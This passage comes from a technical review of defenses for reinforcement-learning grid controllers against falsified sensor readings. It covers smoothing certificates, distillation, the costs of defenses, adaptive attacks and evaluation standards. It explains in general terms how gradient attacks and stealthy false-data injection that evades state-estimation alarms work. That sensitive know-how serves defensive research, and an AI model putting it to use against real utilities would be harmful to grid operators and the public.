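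The proof is harder when an episode has many steps, because the attacker can see how the agent reacted to earlier noise and adjust. The falsified readings then no longer follow a simple shifted bell curve. Kumar and colleagues proved a version of the lemma for such attackers and showed that adapting does not lower the guarantee, because the worst case is equivalent to putting the whole attack budget into one reading at the first step. They also constructed a game in which the bound holds exactly, so nobody can improve the formula without assuming more about the task.

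Take an agent that succeeds on 99% of days with noise of $\sigma=0.02$ per unit, and an attacker who shifts voltage readings by 0.01.

| Attack | Budget $B$ | Guaranteed chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| One reading for one hour | 0.010 | 97% |
| One reading for 24 hours | 0.049 | 45% |
| Five readings for 24 hours | 0.110 | 0.08% |

In the second row, $B$ is $0.01\sqrt{24}$, or 2.45 standard deviations of the noise. The unattacked success rate of 99% corresponds to 2.33 standard deviations, so the guaranteed success rate under attack is $\Phi(2.33-2.45)$, or about 0.45. With five falsified readings, $B$ rises to 5.48 standard deviations and the guaranteed success rate is close to zero. An error of 0.01 per unit is small, and a feeder has many more than five voltages. $B$ also grows with the number of steps. For an agent that acts every five minutes, a single falsified reading would give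 a $B$ of 0.17 over a day.

The designer can add more noise, but the noise itself causes the agent to make mistakes. With $T=0.99$, the earlier threshold controller never fails while readings are off by less than 0.04. Suppose the designer adds noise with $\sigma=0.02$, and the voltage each hour is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.93 and 1.05, independently of the hour before. The noise alone then causes a violation in about 0.27% of hours, so only 94% of days pass without one. If an attacker also shifts the reading by 0.01 in the worse direction every hour, the figure drops to about 80%, and the theorem guarantees only 18%. Without the noise, the controller would have no violations under the same attack.

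This example puts smoothing at a disadvantage, because a threshold controller has none of the erratic responses to tiny changes that smoothing is good at removing. But it shows that the guaranteed result can be far below the actual one. A day on the feeder consists of 24 separate decisions with limited consequences, while the formula must also cover cases where the whole outcome depends on the first reading.

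### What happened in tests of smoothing

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on two Atari games, balancing a pole on a cart, and driving a small car up a hill. They also added noise during training, but no attacks. To estimate the guarantee, they ran each smoothed agent for 10,000 episodes without an attacker and applied the formula to the distribution of scores. On Pong and the pole-balancing task, the guaranteed score was higher than what undefended agents earned under an actual attack.

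Kumar and colleagues had to shorten Pong to a single point, around 100 steps, because the guarantees did not hold up over a full game. When they attacked the smoothed agents, the agents did much better than guaranteed, and they could not tell whether the guarantee was loose or the attack was weak. A utility that wanted such a guarantee would have to run the thousands of episodes in a simulator, so the result would apply only to the simulated feeder. It would also cover only falsified readings. If an attacker disconnects a line, the grid changes and the theorem no longer applies.

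Smoothing can also protect single decisions, which may suit topology control better. Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *CROP*, average a DQN's action values over many noisy copies of the same state. The gap between the best action and the runner-up then determines a radius within which no false reading can change the choice:

$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(q_1)-\Phi^{-1}(q_2)\Big)$$

Here $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the two averaged values, rescaled so that the lowest possible value is 0 and the highest is 1. With $q_1=0.8$, $q_2=0.4$ and $\sigma=0.02$, the radius is about 0.011. More noise makes the values steadier but also brings them closer together, so each task has a best amount of noise. In Pong, Wu and colleagues found that the protected radius rose and fell periodically during play. If the same happened on a grid, an operator could see the hours when a controller's decisions are easiest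 to overturn.

The rescaling is a weak point because, as Sun, Gao and Weng (2024) note in *Breaking the Barrier*, nobody knows the true range of a network's values, and estimating it from a sample of states can make the radius look too large. In their example, a range of −10 to 10 gives a radius of 0.007, and a range of −3.5 to 3.5 gives 0.086. This could matter a great deal on a grid, where a near-blackout missing from the sample may have a far lower value than any ordinary state. Sun and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring the share of noisy copies for which the network prefers each action, which always lies between 0% and 100%.

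Sun and colleagues found that existing smoothed agents earned much less than ordinary agents when not under attack and were hardly more robust when attacked. Earlier tests had also overstated the smoothed agents' robustness because the attacks did not account for the smoothing noise. They designed an attack that adds the same kind of noise while it searches for a harmful reading. On the game Freeway, a smoothed agent scored 34 without an attack, 32 under ordinary PGD and 6.6 under the new attack. On RoadRunner, the corresponding scores were 47,480, 17,740 and 0.

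Those figures come from their improved DQN, which puts a denoiser in front of an already trained network. The denoiser learns to recover the true state from the noisy one, so the noise reduces the network's performance less. For PPO, they train the policy with noise from the start and use the median of its outputs, which a few extreme values hardly affect. Across several tasks, their agents earned on average 2.16 times as much reward under the strongest attack as earlier smoothed agents, and 2.13 times as much as agents with other robust training. A good average can still include a complete failure, such as the zero on RoadRunner.

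The median version might be useful for inverters and batteries, which take continuous commands. Sun and colleagues can bound how far an attack moves the command, although guaranteeing no change at all is impossible. If the attacker's shift in a step is half the noise level, the median command stays between the 31st and 69th percentiles of the commands that noise alone would produce. When those two percentiles are close together, the attacker can change the command only slightly in that step.

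### Noise is not the same as a steady controller

Researchers also use the word "smooth" for agents trained with a penalty, which causes some confusion. One such penalty, the policy regularizer, changes the network's weights and needs no noise at run time, but by itself it gives no guarantee about a whole episode. Policy smoothing can be added to any existing policy, though it works better if the policy has learned to cope with noise.

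An agent trained with a penalty on jerky actions, such as PowerGym's penalty for frequent switching, may still be easy to fool. If an attacker reports every voltage 0.03 too high for a whole day, the agent can make one wrong adjustment and keep it, so its behavior looks steady. An agent that barely reacts to false readings may also switch often because real demand swings. Less switching reduces wear on equipment and limits the damage a single false reading can do, but it does not show that the agent resists a sustained attack.

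### Copying the agent into a less sensitive network

*Robust distillation* trains a second network, the student, to imitate the original agent, the teacher, without changing the teacher. In *Adversary Agnostic Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Qu, Ong and colleagues (2020) wanted a student that resists attacks without ever seeing one, partly because generating attacks during training takes a lot of computation and partly because a defense learned from one attack may fail against another.

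Their reasoning begins with the gap $G(s)$ between the student's probability for the teacher's action and its probability for the strongest alternative. The student keeps choosing the right action as long as the gap stays positive. For a small falsification $\delta$, the gap is approximately

$$G(s+\delta)\;\approx\;G(s)+\delta\cdot\nabla_s G(s)$$

The attacker chooses $\delta$, but the designer can influence the other two quantities by making the gap large and its slope $\nabla_s G$ small.

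The first part of the training loss widens the gap between the probabilities of the teacher's action and its strongest rival. It raises the probability of the teacher's action and spreads the rest evenly over the other actions. Suppose there are five actions and the student gives the teacher's action a probability of 0.6. The gap is 0.25 if one rival has 0.35, but 0.5 if all four rivals have 0.1. The second part, a *Jacobian penalty*, reduces how strongly the first part of the loss reacts to each input. If the gap shrinks by 5 for each unit of change in a reading, a shift of 0.05 reduces it by 0.25. That closes the gap when one rival has 0.35, but only halves it when the rivals are equal.

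The teacher was an advanced variant of DQN, and the student learned from 100,000 of its decisions in each of five Atari games. The table shows average scores without an attack and under a ten-step PGD attack that could change each pixel by up to 1/255 of its brightness range. The regularized DQN is the version that Zhang and colleagues trained with convex relaxation.

| Game | Ordinary DQN | DQN with policy regularizer | Distilled student |
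|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Heist | 1,308 / 564 | 1,235 / 1,232 | 1,617 / 1,621 |
| Boxing | 71 / 5 | not reported | 74 / 82 |
| Freeway | 34 / 0 | 30 / 30 | 34 / 34 |
| Pong | 21 / −21 | 21 / 21 | 21 / 21 |
| RoadRunner | 45,534 / 0 | 44,638 / 44,732 | 29,252 / 32,076 |

The student kept its score under attack in every game, and mostly did so even when the attack was three times as large. Its teacher was not robust, and attacks cut the teacher's score to almost nothing on Freeway and RoadRunner, so the student's robustness came from the new loss. The high scores on Bank Heist are probably partly due to the stronger teacher, since the other two columns come from a different study that used an older kind of agent. On RoadRunner the student lost much of the teacher's skill, and the regularized DQN was clearly better. The weight of the Jacobian penalty also needs some care, since 0.01 worked best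 in most cases and the score on Bank Heist collapsed once the weight exceeded 1.

All of the attacks in these tests follow the network's gradients, which limits what the results show about grids. Qu and colleagues point out that a small Jacobian gives such attacks less information, so a network can look robust because the attacker can't tell which way to push. For example, a voltage controller might switch abruptly at a reading of 0.95. Its output has zero slope at 0.94 and at 0.96, so the Jacobian penalty is zero at both points, but a false shift of 0.02 still reverses the command. The policy regularizer would catch this because it searches the whole range of possible false readings around the true state. Qu and colleagues argue that a wide gap reduces this problem, but they did not test the student against a learned adversary, which needs no gradients.

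The closest method to distillation on a power network is probably the gradient leveling of Dai and colleagues. It appears to act on the same kind of sensitivity, but through a penalty in the agents' own training, without a teacher or student.

Distillation should be fairly easy to try on a grid, because some topology agents, such as binbinchen, already start by imitating a teacher program. Researchers could add the gap and Jacobian terms to that stage, then attack agents trained with and without them. They would need to check the student's training data, though. A teacher that always sees accurate readings rarely lets the grid get into serious trouble, so its record contains few examples of recovery. After being fooled once, a student may face a state that its teacher never had to handle.

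## How much normal performance do the defenses cost?

In grid simulations, defenses have done little harm to normal performance. Three studies found that the defended agent did better than the undefended one when nobody was attacking. Three others found that it did worse, and the largest loss with a published figure is a 12% rise in wasted power. The gains are harder to explain than the losses, because the earlier threshold example suggests that robustness should reduce normal performance. In that example, a controller that allowed for errors of 0.02 in its readings had to act twice as often, even on quiet days.

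The table compares each defended agent with the undefended agent from the same study. Chen and colleagues tested their volt-var agent, which reads forecast intervals, only with forecasts, so their figures include ordinary forecast errors. *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah, 2024) reports the same battery experiments as Broda-Milian's earlier study. It shows the loss from alternating training (ATLA) only in a chart, so that is the one result without a number.

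| Study | Defense | Measure without an attack | Undefended | Defended | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Training against random outages | Reward | 41.2 | 42.2 | 1.0 point better |
| Pan and colleagues | Training against load-weighted outages | Reward | 41.2 | 44.9 | 3.7 points better |
| Pan and colleagues | Training against the learned attacker | Reward | 41.2 | 56.3 | 15.1 points better |
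| Pan and colleagues | Training against the learned attacker | Steps survived, of 864 | 738 | 864 | 17% longer |
| Chung and Zhang | Training on FGSM attacks | Daily reward | −7.11 | −6.88 | 3% better |
| Chung and Zhang | Training on PGD attacks | Daily reward | −7.11 | −6.73 | 5% better |
| Li and colleagues | Policy regularizer | Daily profit, yuan | 8,746 | 8,983 | 3% better |
| Chen and colleagues | Forecast intervals, 13-bus feeder | Power losses, megawatts | 0.0380 | 0.0411 | 8% worse |
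| Chen and colleagues | Forecast intervals, 123-bus feeder | Power losses, megawatts | 0.128 | 0.133 | 4% worse |
| Chen and colleagues | Forecast intervals, 8500-node feeder | Power losses, megawatts | 0.350 | 0.392 | 12% worse |
| Wan and colleagues | Replacing or swapping readings | Reward | −2,301 | −2,415 | 5% worse |
| Broda-Milian and colleagues | ATLA | Energy use, cost, daily peak, ramping | – | – | worse |

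The percentages cannot be compared across rows because each study uses its own score. For Pan and colleagues, the table gives points instead of percentages because zero on their scale is the result of doing nothing.

### Higher losses and extra load shedding

The agent with forecast intervals kept every voltage inside the band but wasted more power than ordinary DDPG on all three feeders. It also had the lowest reward on the 13-bus feeder during training, when there were no forecast errors because all the agents received the actual load and solar output. Chen and colleagues suggest that it gives up some efficiency to stay within the voltage limits.

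Some of that extra power loss comes from how the defended agent learned rather than from the need to keep voltages safe. On the 13-bus feeder, the conventional optimizer also had no violations and lost only 0.0360 megawatts, less than either DDPG agent. On the two larger feeders, the optimizer lost more than the agent, which Chen and colleagues attribute to errors in its simplified grid model.

The measured performance loss also depends on the baseline. On the 8500-node feeder, the defended agent wasted 73% more power than DQN, which lost 0.227 megawatts. But DQN left about 8% of phase voltages outside the band, and an agent that breaks some of the limits has more freedom to cut losses. Ordinary DDPG is the fairer comparison because it uses the same algorithm and network sizes as the defended agent.

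The difference in cost is modest. Chen and colleagues price lost energy at $20 per megawatt-hour. On the 8500-node feeder, the extra 0.042 megawatts of losses amounts to 368 megawatt-hours a year, or about $7,400. That is roughly $6 a year for each of the feeder's 1,177 loads.

For load shedding, Wan, Zeng and Sun's results show a 5% lower reward for a defended agent that is not under attack, although their paper, *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Emergency Control*, concludes that the defenses do not weaken the agent in that case. Voltages fell short of the required recovery curve for the same share of time with or without the defenses, so the defended agent probably shed more load than it needed to, which the reward also penalizes. The defense could easily cause this when it replaces the latest voltage reading with the stored one that differs most from it.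 Voltages rise after a fault, so that stored reading is usually old and low, which makes the grid look worse to the agent than it is.

The paper lists the same unattacked reward, to two decimal places, for the version that replaces the latest reading and the version that swaps two readings. The two versions give the agent different inputs, so their rewards would probably differ at least slightly, and one of the figures may be a copying error. Wan and colleagues also don't say at what share of steps the defense ran in this test. It protected best when it ran at every step, and it probably lowers normal performance most then too.

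The ATLA battery agent did worse than the ordinary agent on all four measures in the table, including energy use. Fixed charging levels caused no such loss, but only after Broda-Milian and colleagues had tested different numbers of levels and chosen the best.

### How often would attacks have to happen?

A defense that costs a little in normal operation is worth having only if attacks are common enough. Let $c$ be what the defense loses without an attack, $b$ what it gains during one, and $f$ the share of cases in which an attack takes place. The defense pays off when $f\,b>(1-f)\,c$, or

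$$f>\frac{c}{b+c}$$

For load shedding, $c$ is 113 points of reward. Replacing the latest reading gained about 17,700 points on average over the five targeted attacks. If the reward reflects the real harm, the defense is worth using when attackers interfere in more than 0.6% of emergencies, or about one in 160. Very few utilities could rule out attacks at that rate.

ATLA is much harder to justify. The hidden attack on the ordinary battery agent raised the building's energy use by 2.5% of its use with no controller, so a defense could save at most that much. If ATLA raised unattacked energy use by 1%, attacks would have to run at least 40% of the time before it saved any energy overall. If it raised energy use by more than 2.5%, it could never save energy against this attack.

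The case for a defense is stronger for ramping, because the same attack raised it by 14.2%. A defense that worsened normal ramping by 1% would be worthwhile if attacks ran at least 7% of the time. This supports Broda-Milian and colleagues' suggestion to reserve ATLA for large storage plants.

### Why would a defended agent do better without an attack?

If a defended agent outperforms the undefended agent on an unattacked grid, the undefended agent was not already doing as well as possible.

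The evidence is mostly against longer training as the explanation, though it would be the simplest one. Pan and colleagues don't say whether their undefended agent also got the 100 extra epochs that the defended agents spent under attack. But the agents that faced random outages got the same extra epochs and gained only one point, well within the spread of the three copies. Chung and Zhang list the same 9,000 episodes for all their voltage agents, so extra episodes cannot explain their result.

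For topology control, a better explanation is that ordinary training contains too few hard cases. The gain rose with the strength of the opponent, from 1.0 point with random outages to 3.7 with load-weighted outages and 15.1 with the learned attacker. Even without attacks, the test grid sometimes loses lines to maintenance and environmental hazards, so an agent that has practiced on damaging outages is better prepared for normal operation too. The agent trained against the learned attacker avoided blackouts in all ten test scenarios, while every other version had at least one.

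Pan and colleagues' figures don't establish their further claim that the training lowered operating costs. They infer this from the higher reward, but an agent that survives longer collects more reward even if it runs the grid no more cheaply. They published five results without attacks for versions of this agent, including one from a separate test in which an undefended copy scored 47.9 points and survived 790 steps. Across all five, each extra step survived goes with about 0.12 more points. The best defended agent follows the same pattern, so longer survival could account for its whole gain. The gain also shrinks to 8.4 points when measured against the undefended copy from the separate test.

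Training with outages does not always improve normal performance. Van der Sar and colleagues' agents that trained against an opponent did much worse than agents trained without one on grids that were not attacked. An agent probably benefits only from outages it can learn to survive.

A high score without attacks is also a poor guide to robustness. The undefended agent that Pan and colleagues used, which had won its competition, scored 47.9 without an attack, while the third-placed agent scored 2.7. When both faced an attacker trained on a much weaker agent, the winner's score fell to −23.1 and the third-placed agent's to −6.8. Pan and colleagues suggest that the third-placed agent held up better because it combines two agents and chooses between their actions.

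A shortage of hard cases is a less convincing explanation in voltage control, because a false reading does not make the feeder itself harder to control. Chung and Zhang suggest wider exploration, which would make sense if the agent acted on false readings during training, since strange commands lead to unfamiliar states. But in the algorithm as printed, the agent never acts on false readings.

The false readings change the agent's value estimates, which might itself help. Q-networks tend to overestimate, so an attack that lowers the estimates would partly cancel the error. PGD lowers them more than FGSM, and training on PGD gave the larger gain, which is consistent with this explanation. But the evidence comes from only two agents, and Chung and Zhang report no spread across training runs. Training another agent with random noise in place of the attacks would help separate the explanations.

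The undefended voltage agent also had plenty of room to improve, since it had 13 violations a day even without an attack. The PGD-trained agent earned 0.38 more reward per day. Under PowerGym's formula, removing all 13 violations would account for that gain only if they averaged 0.03 per unit beyond the voltage limits, at about 0.92 or 1.08. If they were smaller, the defended agent must also have reduced power losses or switching. Chung and Zhang don't report how many violations the defended agents had without an attack, so the source of the gain is unclear.

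For energy scheduling, neither new situations nor wider exploration can be the main reason. The agent that Li and colleagues trained always acts on the true state. The regularizer may instead stop it from overreacting to ordinary swings in wind and demand. Li and colleagues tested the agent on four versions of the energy system:

| Version of the system | Undefended profit, yuan | Defended profit, yuan | Gain |
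|---|---|---|---|
| Heat store and demand response | 8,746 | 8,983 | 2.7% |
| Heat store only | 7,912 | 7,934 | 0.3% |
| Demand response only | 7,742 | 8,443 | 9.1% |
| Neither | 7,068 | 7,378 | 4.4% |

Heat storage absorbs the effects of a hasty decision, so a steadier agent should help most in versions without it. The two versions without storage did show the larger gains, which makes this explanation plausible, but all the figures come from one typical day of demand and wind.

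These gains also explain part of the 10% advantage that Li and colleagues reported under attack. In the version with both the heat store and demand response, the defended agent earned 788 yuan more than the undefended one during the attack. It also earned 236 yuan more without an attack, so about 30% of the advantage did not come from protection against the attack.

### Costs outside the main score

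An agent's total reward may not reveal extra wear on equipment. Chen and colleagues' reward penalizes every change to a regulator or capacitor, but their comparison of the agents covers only power losses and voltages. They plot one day of device commands, and only for the defended agent, so it is unclear whether its safer voltages required more switching. Chung and Zhang counted their voltage agents' switching only under attack, which leaves the same question open for normal operation. In both cases, lower losses or fewer violations could offset extra switching in the total reward, but the utility would still have to replace worn equipment sooner.

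Defenses also make training require more computation. Chung and Zhang say that PGD increases the computation but give no figure. If an ordinary update needs one gradient calculation, their settings imply that PGD training needs about ten times as many gradient calculations as ordinary training, and FGSM training about 1.4 times as many. The running time grows by less, because simulating the feeder takes as long as before. Chung and Zhang also expected PGD to slow learning slightly, but their training curves don't show this.

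Pan and colleagues first had to train an attacker, and their defense then doubled the agent's own training. Dini and colleagues lengthened the training of their frequency controllers by only a tenth. A utility would do this training in advance, but might have to repeat it whenever the grid changes substantially.

Forecast intervals add little to the agent's decision time. Chen and colleagues' defended agent took 2.94 milliseconds per decision on the 13-bus feeder, compared with 2.63 for ordinary DDPG, and the two were about equally fast on the largest feeder. These times apparently exclude calculating the intervals, which happens separately.

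The loss of normal performance also depends on how the designer tunes the defense. Dini and colleagues found that the size of the false readings and the number of retraining episodes strongly affect frequency control without an attack. They advise choosing both so that the agents' commands on an unattacked grid stay close to those of the original agents. The small loss in their plots is therefore partly a result of this tuning, and they don't state what size of false readings they chose. Smaller false readings preserve normal performance but prepare the agents for weaker attacks. A designer who follows this advice limits the performance loss first and then has to check how much protection remains.

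## How far can the reported gains be trusted?

Most of the reported gains are probably real for the attacks tested, but few tests included an attacker who studies the defended agent and looks for its remaining weaknesses. Among ten of the main grid studies, only two clearly included one, and their gains from robust training were fairly modest.

### When the attack is too weak

A defended agent can score well because it is safer or because the attack failed to find its weak points, and the score alone does not show which.

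Take the earlier voltage controller with a threshold of 0.97, and suppose a neural network makes the decision. It raises the voltage with probability

$$p(v)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-1000\,(0.97-v)}}$$

where $v$ is the voltage reading. At a true voltage of 0.94, $p$ is 1 to within one part in ten trillion, so the controller almost certainly corrects the violation. Now let an attacker shift the reading by up to 0.04. FGSM computes the slope of $p$ at 0.94 to see which way to push. That slope is so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero, so the attack leaves the reading alone and the test records no harm. Yet a reading of 0.98 would lower $p$ to about 0.00005, and the violation would continue. Even random errors, spread evenly between −0.04 and 0.04, would fool the controller one time in eight.

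Adversarial training can produce this kind of flat slope without making the agent any safer. One warning sign is a gradient attack that does less damage than random errors of the same size. The remedy is an *adaptive attack*, one designed or retrained for the defended agent. In this example, trying both ends of the allowed range would be enough. For a real agent, the tester could train an attacker by trial and error, as Zhang and colleagues did for simulated robots.

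The problem is familiar outside power systems. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of attacks and defenses, note that neural networks with state-of-the-art defenses may still be vulnerable to more sophisticated attacks. Chung and Zhang's FGSM-trained voltage agent is a grid example, since its weakness appeared only in the PGD test. Chung and Zhang expect their PGD-trained agent to resist weaker attacks too, because researchers regard PGD as the strongest attack that uses only gradients. That argument does not cover attackers who plan several hours ahead or who need no gradients.

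### What else a sound test needs

A tester should also raise the perturbation budget until the defense fails, because the budget at which it fails is more informative than success at a single budget. Every defense fails at some point, since an attacker who can replace all the readings controls all the information the agent receives. Wang and Pal (2023), in *Destabilizing attack and robust defense for inverter-based microgrids*, look for the attack that destabilizes a microgrid with the least effort. Their attacker changes the inverters' control settings rather than the readings, but researchers could judge any defense by how much it raises that minimum effort.

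The number of test scenarios limits what a perfect record can prove. The best agent that Pan and colleagues trained avoided blackouts in all ten unattacked scenarios. An agent with a true blackout rate of 26% per scenario would still do this one time in 20. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, an agent would have to complete about 300 independent scenarios without a blackout.

Repeated training runs show whether a gain could be luck. Under the learned attacker, Pan and colleagues' three defended copies survived on average almost 290 steps longer than the undefended copies. The standard errors of these averages were 16 steps for the defended copies and 10 for the undefended ones, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap.

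Finally, the false readings should be able to pass the utility's own checks. Control centers estimate the grid's state $x$ from the measurements $z$ and then test how well the two fit. Li and colleagues, in their energy-scheduling study, give the usual test as

$$\|z-h(x)\|_2\le\tau$$

where $h(x)$ is what the meters should read in state $x$ and $\tau$ is the alarm threshold. Suppose an attacker wants the control center to believe that the state is $x+c$, and adds $h(x+c)-h(x)$ to the measurements. The mismatch is then

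$$z+h(x+c)-h(x)-h(x+c)=z-h(x)$$

which is exactly what it was before the attack. But this only works if the attacker changes the power flows around a bus to match its false voltage. FGSM pushes each reading separately and will rarely produce such a consistent set. Tests with unrestricted false readings may therefore make a defense look worse than it would be in practice, because many of the attacks would set off an alarm. Li and colleagues describe the check but do not report whether their false temperatures would pass it.

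### Does robustness to one disturbance carry over to another?

Often it does not, according to a very large experiment on teams of agents. In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) trained teams on 18 tasks involving robot hands, drones, traffic lights and the voltage of distribution networks. They used 34 configurations and five random seeds per task, for a total of 3,060 teams. They tested every team without disturbance and under 13 kinds of disturbance. Six kinds falsified what the agents saw, six altered their actions and one changed the environment. Most came in a weak version affecting all agents and a version twice as strong affecting only one.

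A team of agents that coped well with one kind of false observation tended to cope with the others. Its results under false observations were a much weaker guide to how it would handle altered actions or a changed environment. On a grid, these three disturbances correspond roughly to false readings, hijacked inverters and line outages. Robustness to a weak disturbance of all agents was also a poor predictor of robustness to a strong disturbance of one.

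The second result is less certain than the first. The published degrees of freedom suggest that the statistical tests counted each pair of disturbances twice. Counting each pair once would roughly halve the test statistics. The difference between kinds of disturbance would still be significant at the 5% level, but the difference between one agent and all agents would not.

The teams also trained without any disturbance, so the experiment measured how far robustness carries over when training did not aim for it. Li, Mao and colleagues point to two earlier methods that did train for robustness, but whose protection did not carry over to another kind of disturbance. One trained agents to resist altered actions, but they remained vulnerable to false observations. The other trained agents against small disturbances of the whole team, but they failed when a large disturbance hit a single member.

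The study also found that choosing better training settings, such as a higher learning rate for the network that estimates future reward, raised robustness by 35% on average without any defense. This figure is somewhat optimistic, because Li, Mao and colleagues picked the best settings for each task using the same measures they then reported. But a grid researcher who tunes the defended agent carefully and leaves the comparison agent at default settings could report a gain of that size even if the defense is useless. Researchers can avoid this by comparing the new defense with an established one and tuning both equally.

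Under mild disturbances, the teams with the best normal performance were usually the most robust, but this relationship weakened as the disturbances became more severe. A defended agent may therefore do well on a mild test simply because it is the better controller, as may have happened in Chung and Zhang's comparison.

The experiments took about 230,000 GPU hours, or roughly 75 hours per team. A grid study needs far less computing. Running an undefended agent, a new defense and an established one with five seeds each would take about 1,100 hours at that rate, or less than seven weeks on one GPU.

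### How the grid studies score

The table applies these standards to ten studies that proposed a defense. A dash means that the question does not apply or that the answer is unclear, and a 1 under training runs means that the researchers reported no repeats. "Partly" has a different meaning in each column:

- For adaptive attacks, the researchers recomputed a standard gradient attack on the defended network.
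- For other kinds of attack, they tried a different recipe for the same kind of tampering.
- For other robust methods, they compared variants of their own approach.
- For data checks, they considered detection but did not test the attack against a detector.

| Study and task | Adaptive attack | Budget above training | Other kinds of attack | Test scenarios | Training runs | Other robust method | Data checks |
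|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omnes and colleagues, line outages | no | no | no | 24 weeks | 1 | no | – |
| Pan and colleagues, line outages | no | no | partly | 10 of up to 3 days | 3 | yes | – |
| Chung and Zhang, voltage | partly | no | partly | 50 days | 1 | partly | no |
| Amiri, voltage | yes | – | – | – | 5 | yes | – |
| Liu and Wu, voltage | no | – | no | 2 feeders | 5 | yes | – |
| Chen and colleagues, voltage | no | – | no | 8,295 half-hours | several | no | – |
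| Dini and colleagues, frequency | no | – | partly | – | – | – | partly |
| Wan and colleagues, load shedding | no | – | partly | – | – | no | partly |
| Li and colleagues, energy scheduling | no | – | no | 50 days | 1 | no | partly |
| Broda-Milian and colleagues, battery | yes | – | yes | 1 year | – | partly | yes |

Pan and colleagues also trained agents against the load-weighted opponent that Omnes and colleagues had proposed, so their study counts as including another robust method. It is marked "no" for adaptive attacks because the attacker stayed fixed. They left training in which both sides keep learning to future work.

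Liu and Wu's agent and Chen and colleagues' agent were meant to cope with wrong line data and wrong forecasts, so leaving out an attacker is a flaw only if someone cites these studies as evidence of protection against attacks.

The largest gains come from weaker tests. Chung and Zhang eliminated voltage violations, but under attacks like those used in training. Kumar and Ravikumar, whose study is not in the table, also eliminated them, but in a test covering a single simulated day. Amiri and Broda-Milian and colleagues, who designed attacks against the defended agents, found smaller or mixed benefits. The tasks differ too much for a firm conclusion, but we would expect this pattern if weak tests exaggerate the benefits.

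### One grid agent, three attackers

Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, propose a standard way to test topology agents. They applied it to an existing agent on a 14-bus grid in Grid2Op, averaging over 35 episodes of up to four weeks each. Three programs, one at a time, falsify the agent's readings of generation, load and line flow without changing the grid itself.

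The *random* attacker imitates faulty equipment. At each step, it adds a new error with a set probability. One error in five replaces a reading with zero, and the rest multiply it by a random factor. An error lasts half an hour on average, so even when a new one starts at every step, only about six are active at a time. The *gradient* attacker uses PGD with estimated gradients, following Chen, Arnold and colleagues, with a limit of 10% per reading. The *learned* attacker is a Q-learning agent that chooses when to attack. It can replace up to three readings with zero or a very large number, or use FGSM to push the controller toward a particular action.

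| Attacker | Reward and survival, relative to no attack | Actions changed per 1,000 steps | Average time for the grid to return toward its unattacked state, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 20% chance per step | above 90% | 6.1 | 331 |
| Random, new error every step | not all above 90% | 33.7 | 304 |
| Gradient | above 90% | 1.7 | 452 |
| Learned | below 30% | 53.4 | 1,057 |

This agent would have seemed robust if it had been tested against only the random and gradient attackers. The gradient attacker changed fewer actions than occasional random faults did. That was the warning sign in the voltage example, though here the random errors could be larger. The same attack method had badly damaged Chen, Arnold and colleagues' agent with half the budget. Either the newer agent is much less sensitive, or the estimated slopes no longer show where it is weak.

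The learned attacker may succeed partly because it falsifies readings by larger amounts. Tjhay and colleagues state a 10% limit for it too, but it can also set a reading to zero or a very large number, which is far outside that limit. An operator might also notice a busy line that suddenly reports no flow. Running the learned attacker with only its 10% changes would show how much of the damage comes from good timing.

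Tjhay and colleagues measure robustness and resilience separately. Robustness covers how much reward the agent loses, how often its decisions change and how long the grid survives. Resilience concerns recovery, and its measures include the time from the start of a disturbance to the lowest reward, the time from that low back to the highest reward, and the area between the attacked and unattacked reward curves. In one run under the gradient attacker, performance declined for about 190 steps, or 16 hours, and then recovered over about 110 steps.

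Some of the resilience figures are misleading on their own. The learned attacker caused the fewest separate declines in reward, 0.38 per 1,000 steps compared with at least 0.62 for the others, probably because blackouts ended the episodes before a second decline could begin. Li, Mao and colleagues measure recovery by starting a new episode from the disturbed state and letting the agents continue without further interference. A grid study could use that method to test whether an agent can recover once the attack stops.

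The framework has a regulatory purpose. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires protection against attacks, including "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". Tjhay and colleagues note that the act gives no method for measuring robustness. They connect their measures to ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard for testing neural networks. The count of changed decisions corresponds to the standard's "stability" property, and survival without a grid failure corresponds to "reachability". They have not set pass marks but plan to do so with the people who would rely on the agent. No later grid study appears to have adopted the framework, and the 2026 studies by Chung and Zhang, Amiri, and Dini and colleagues all use their own measures.

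### The case for imperfect defenses

Defenders of these methods can argue that a measured improvement is worth having even without a guarantee. Even the guarantee that policy smoothing provides can be very weak over a whole day. Grid operators already rely on rules that cover only some dangers, such as the N-1 principle, which guarantees nothing after two simultaneous failures. A utility that has decided to use a learned controller would reasonably prefer one that lasts about a day under attack to one that lasts a few hours. Keeping the controller's design secret is a poor alternative, because Pan and colleagues' attacker also worked against agents it had never trained on.

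They can also reply that a controller rarely acts alone. In Tjhay and colleagues' setting, the agent only recommends an action, along with its predicted effect, and a human dispatcher can accept it, ask for an explanation or look for an alternative. Another safeguard is a "shield", a program that checks the agent's commands while the agent is running. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) tests one on a grid with 59 lines, in episodes of at most 200 steps, or less than 17 hours. An attacker with Pan and colleagues' limit of one strike every 50 steps could strike about four times in a full episode.

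This argument depends on the backup having its own information. Suppose a defended agent issues a harmful command in one attack out of ten, and a shield misses one harmful command out of ten. If the two fail independently, one attack in a hundred succeeds. But if the shield checks commands against the same falsified readings the agent used, it may approve the commands the agent got wrong, and up to one attack in ten succeeds. A dispatcher who sees those readings may make the same mistake, and load shedding happens too fast for a dispatcher to step in.

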